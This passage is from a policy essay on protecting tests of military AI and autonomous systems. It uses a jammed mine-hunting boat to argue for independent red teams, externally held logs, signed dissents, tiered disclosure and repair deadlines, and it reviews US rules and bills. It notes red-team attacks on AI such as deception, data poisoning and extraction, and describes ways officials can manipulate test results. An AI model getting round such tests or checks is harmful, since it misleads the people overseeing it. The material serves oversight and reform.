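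The person with power to overrule a red team should have no responsibility for the schedule. This rule has the weakest evidence of the six, mainly cases like Millennium Challenge, where control repeatedly rewrote the rules for Red. Outsiders can check this only because Van Riper kept the messages. Red's written rules didn't protect it, because the people who needed the exercise to continue could change them.

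An unrestricted red team's jamming can disturb civilian ships or cause a boat to lose its way and hit one. If the team wins in the first hour, hundreds of people may be left with nothing to do. An office can evade the rule by writing a charter that permits jamming only on frequencies the boat doesn't use. The red team's leader should be able to refuse to sign such a charter and to put the reason on file.

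The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires live-fire evaluations to include attempts to deceive the AI, poison its data and extract information from it. The manual has no rule on who may or may not call off these attacks on the AI.

### Keep the logs outside the programme

The boat's computer, the jammer and the control room each keep a log. Copies should go to someone outside the programme before the testers leave the range, because people can change the reported failure rate by altering the logs.

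A scorer might attribute four of the nine failures to operator error and drop those runs. That leaves five failures in 26 jammed runs, or 19 percent, which puts the boat back within the limit. Someone with the logs can check whether the operators did anything different in those four runs. They might also find that the jammer was off during three of the "jammed" successes. Excluding those three runs gives nine failures in 27, or 33 percent.

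A case from medicine shows how much it can matter who holds the raw data. In 2001 researchers published Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, and reported that the drug was effective and generally well tolerated. In 2015 an independent team reanalysed the trial using the manufacturer's original records and found that the drug was neither effective nor safe for those patients. One case can't show how often outside analysts would overturn a result, especially since people chose this trial for reanalysis because they already distrusted it.

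The Pentagon's manual has useful rules on data. Test agencies must keep back an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The set must include unfamiliar examples, so developers can't get a good score just by tuning their software to the test. Programme managers have to give testers access to the training data, and test teams must document unexpected behaviour. But the manual also makes the programme manager responsible for establishing, together with the testers, the "trusted agent" who helps look after the test data, so a manager who wants an easy test has some say in who that agent is.

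More data may become available for outsiders to hold. The defence act for 2026 provides for demonstrations of near real-time monitoring on weapon platforms, and the House Armed Services Committee has proposed expanding these demonstrations.

Storing the logs costs little compared with running the test. The bigger problems are secrecy and trade secrets, since spies would target an archive of many weapons' faults, and a vendor may object to an outsider holding its data. Encryption and separate archives for different programmes would reduce both risks. An office could evade the rule by recording too little or by losing files that show failures, so the registered plan should list what each machine must record. If a log is missing, the testers should report the failure rate twice, counting that run first as a success and then as a failure.

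### Let a signed dissent travel with the report

One rule would let the red team's leader attach a dissent to the test summary. Nobody could edit the dissent, and it would appear in every version of the report, including the one-slide briefing. For example, the summary of the boat test might read, "The boat met the requirement, with a failure rate of 15 percent." The leader could add, "The boat failed nine of 30 jammed runs. The 15 percent figure depends on how many runs we jammed."

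The services can already attach comments to DOT&E's annual report, which assesses their systems. A dissent rule would give individual testers the same right when their own organisation writes the summary.

It matters whether a dissenter is sincere. In a psychology experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups that faced a sincere dissenter with groups that faced a devil's advocate, someone appointed to argue against the majority. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of three versions of the devil's advocate. The experiment measured the thinking of small groups over a short discussion, so it can't show that a dissent would change a general's decision. But it suggests that a commander will get less from appointing an officer to "play the sceptic" than from letting anybody on the test team sign a dissent.

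Anyone who signs a written warning takes a risk, as the four sailors did in 2025 when they warned about the Navy's drone boats. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill from U.S. Senator Mark Kelly, would give operators of autonomous weapons a way to report doubts about reliability "without fear of reprisal". Such a promise is hard to enforce, because a superior who wants to punish an officer can write a lukewarm evaluation two years later.

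Some dissents will be wrong or self-serving, and busy readers will stop opening them if every report has ten. Limiting each dissent to one page and requiring run numbers for each claim would keep most of them useful. A programme office that wants to evade the rule will choose agreeable testers, or will classify the dissent at a higher level than the report so that few readers can see both. The second tactic is easy to forbid, because officials can black out any sentence that is too secret for the report's readers and leave the rest attached.

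### Release the result in tiers

DOT&E and the defence committees of Congress should get the full record of the boat's test, including the logs and the dissent. Other units that use the boat or its navigation software need to know that it can leave its lane under jamming, and what to do when that happens. The public should at least learn that the test took place, how many runs it included, and whether the boat met its registered pass marks.

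The Navy may have good reason to keep the 30 percent from an enemy, but then it shouldn't publish the 15 percent either. An average that includes secret failures misleads the public, and it may not protect the secret. If the Navy announces nine failures in 60 runs and a perfect record in the 30 without jamming, anyone can work out that the boat failed nine of the 30 jammed runs. The Navy could instead say that the boat met its mark in normal conditions and that its performance under attack is classified. This is less informative, but nobody will think that the boat passed every test.

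Civil aviation adopted the middle tier after a fatal crash. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the US government started a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report to the agency that regulates them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly.

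People have since sent in more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will use protected channels. It is much harder to show how many crashes the reports prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. The reports can't be used to calculate failure rates either, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

Writing three versions takes time, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. The usual way to evade disclosure is to delay it. An office can promise full disclosure and then spend a year reviewing the text, by which time the Navy has bought the boats. A deadline would help. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, contains a model. After learning of certain security incidents at large AI contractors, the Secretary of Defense would have seven days to send the armed services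 committees a summary, identify the affected model and give an initial assessment of the harm. The draft would also protect classified and proprietary details. The provision covers incidents such as theft and manipulation of AI models, but Congress could apply the same deadline to a failed test.

### Give each finding an owner, a deadline and a new test

The boat's finding might read, "The navigation software left its lane in nine of 30 runs under jamming." The manager who controls that software and the money to change it should own the finding. The Army's experience with Patriot training showed that a safety officer who can only send reminders would be the wrong choice. The owner gets 90 days to close the finding. Until it is closed, the boat doesn't search for mines alone where an enemy could jam it, unless a named admiral accepts the risk in writing for a fixed period.

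The seven cases of repaired and unrepaired military faults suggested that deadlines help, but they were too few to prove it. Software security offers a larger sample. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Of 376 flaws it reported under this deadline between 2019 and 2021, the makers fixed 351, or 93 percent. There was no comparison group without a deadline, and the threat of publication may have mattered more than the date. An armed force can't threaten to publish a weapon's weakness, but it can withhold the next payment or stop using the boat.

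In this example, the logs show that the boat accepts the first position it receives when the satellite signal returns, even if that position is two miles away. Engineers change the software so that it checks each new position against the boat's speed and compass heading. The new test then has three parts:

- The testers repeat the nine failed runs with the same jammer settings. An unrepaired boat that fails 30 percent of the time would have only a 4 percent chance of completing all nine. But a repair that works only for those nine settings would also pass.
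- They make 30 new jammed runs, with timings, directions and strengths from a sealed list that the developers haven't seen. The pass mark is again at most two failures.
- They make 30 runs without jamming, with the same pass mark, to check that the repair hasn't damaged ordinary navigation.

The 30 new jammed runs are the main evidence. If the repair did nothing and the boat's true failure rate is still 30 percent, it has about a 1-in-500 chance of passing. A boat with a true failure rate of 5 percent has an 81 percent chance, so the testers would reject about one good repair in five. With 60 jammed runs and a limit of six failures, the better boat's chance of passing rises to 97 percent. The Navy has to decide whether that improvement is worth another 30 runs.

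The main burden is range time, since the 69 runs would take about nine days at eight runs a day. The House committee has proposed a central list of test facilities and regional test hubs, which could shorten the wait. A tight deadline can also lead to a hasty repair, which is another reason to insist on the new test.

An owner under pressure might repeat the test until the boat passes. A boat whose failure rate stayed at 20 percent would have a 36 percent chance of passing the set of 30 jammed runs at least once in ten attempts. The final report must therefore include every attempt. The owner might also reword the finding as an "accepted risk" and never return to it, so each acceptance needs an expiry date and a signature.

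A useful provision in the Senate committee's draft would require a Pentagon strategy for handling the large number of vulnerabilities that AI can now discover, with measures of how quickly officials confirm, repair and test them. The strategy would also have to update the definition of "vulnerability" to cover flaws in an AI's behaviour and the retraining needed to fix them.

### What US rules already require

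Existing rules contain parts of all six protections, though seldom the part that would be most awkward for a programme office.

| Protection | What US rules include | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered aims | Written test strategies and plans, which DOT&E approves for programmes on its list | No public register |
| Red-team charter | Attacks on the AI in live-fire evaluations | The AI manual names no one who may overrule the attackers |
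| Outside logs | Test data that developers can't see, and records of unexpected behaviour | The programme manager helps establish the data's guardian |
| Signed dissent | Comments by the services on DOT&E's annual report | No matching right for an individual tester |
| Tiered release | An unrestricted version of DOT&E's annual report for Congress | No explicit duty to put it online |
| Owner, deadline and new test | Plans for when to test again after fielding | The AI manual sets no deadline for repairs |

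Most of the detailed rules are in the Pentagon's AI manual and two companion documents that took effect on the same day, 9 December 2024. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general procedures for operational and live-fire tests, and *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) governs test master plans, the nearest American equivalent to registration.

The AI manual was on the Pentagon's website in April 2025, but it may no longer be binding. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office that wrote it, and his Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that Congress hasn't put into law. Before relying on the manual, a tester should look up the current version and ask for a list of waivers.

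Even at full strength, the manual doesn't cover generative AI, such as language models, or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Both were to be added once test procedures had matured. Until then, an AI tool that writes battle plans falls outside the manual, and the mine-hunting boat might too, depending on how its developers trained it.

The 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, is harder to waive. Besides the assessments it orders from DOT&E, it requires the Pentagon to develop a common framework to assess AI models and to tell Congress when it waives its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. These provisions don't specify who keeps a test's logs or who may restrain its red team.

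The 2027 act could add much more, but it was still unfinished on 15 October 2026. On that date, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft.

The committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they select targets, and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that they work against "adaptive adversaries". In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting DOT&E's budget by two-thirds, which would make it hard for the office to carry out even its existing duties.

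The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which one member offered in June, would have the Pentagon hold wargames about AI that matches or exceeds human experts. It would also require regular reports to Congress, but it has no rules on free play or dissent.

The committee's text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would apply DOT&E's duty however the Pentagon bought the system and whether or not it was on the office's oversight list. This would close the gap that lets most fast-track prototypes avoid DOT&E. The bill would also require appropriate tests of changes made after the first operational test, including the boat's new navigation software.

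But the bill has many exemptions, including one for unarmed platforms. The mine-hunting boat carries no weapon, so the bill would not require DOT&E to test it under jamming, even though the crew of the ship behind it could die if the boat left its lane.
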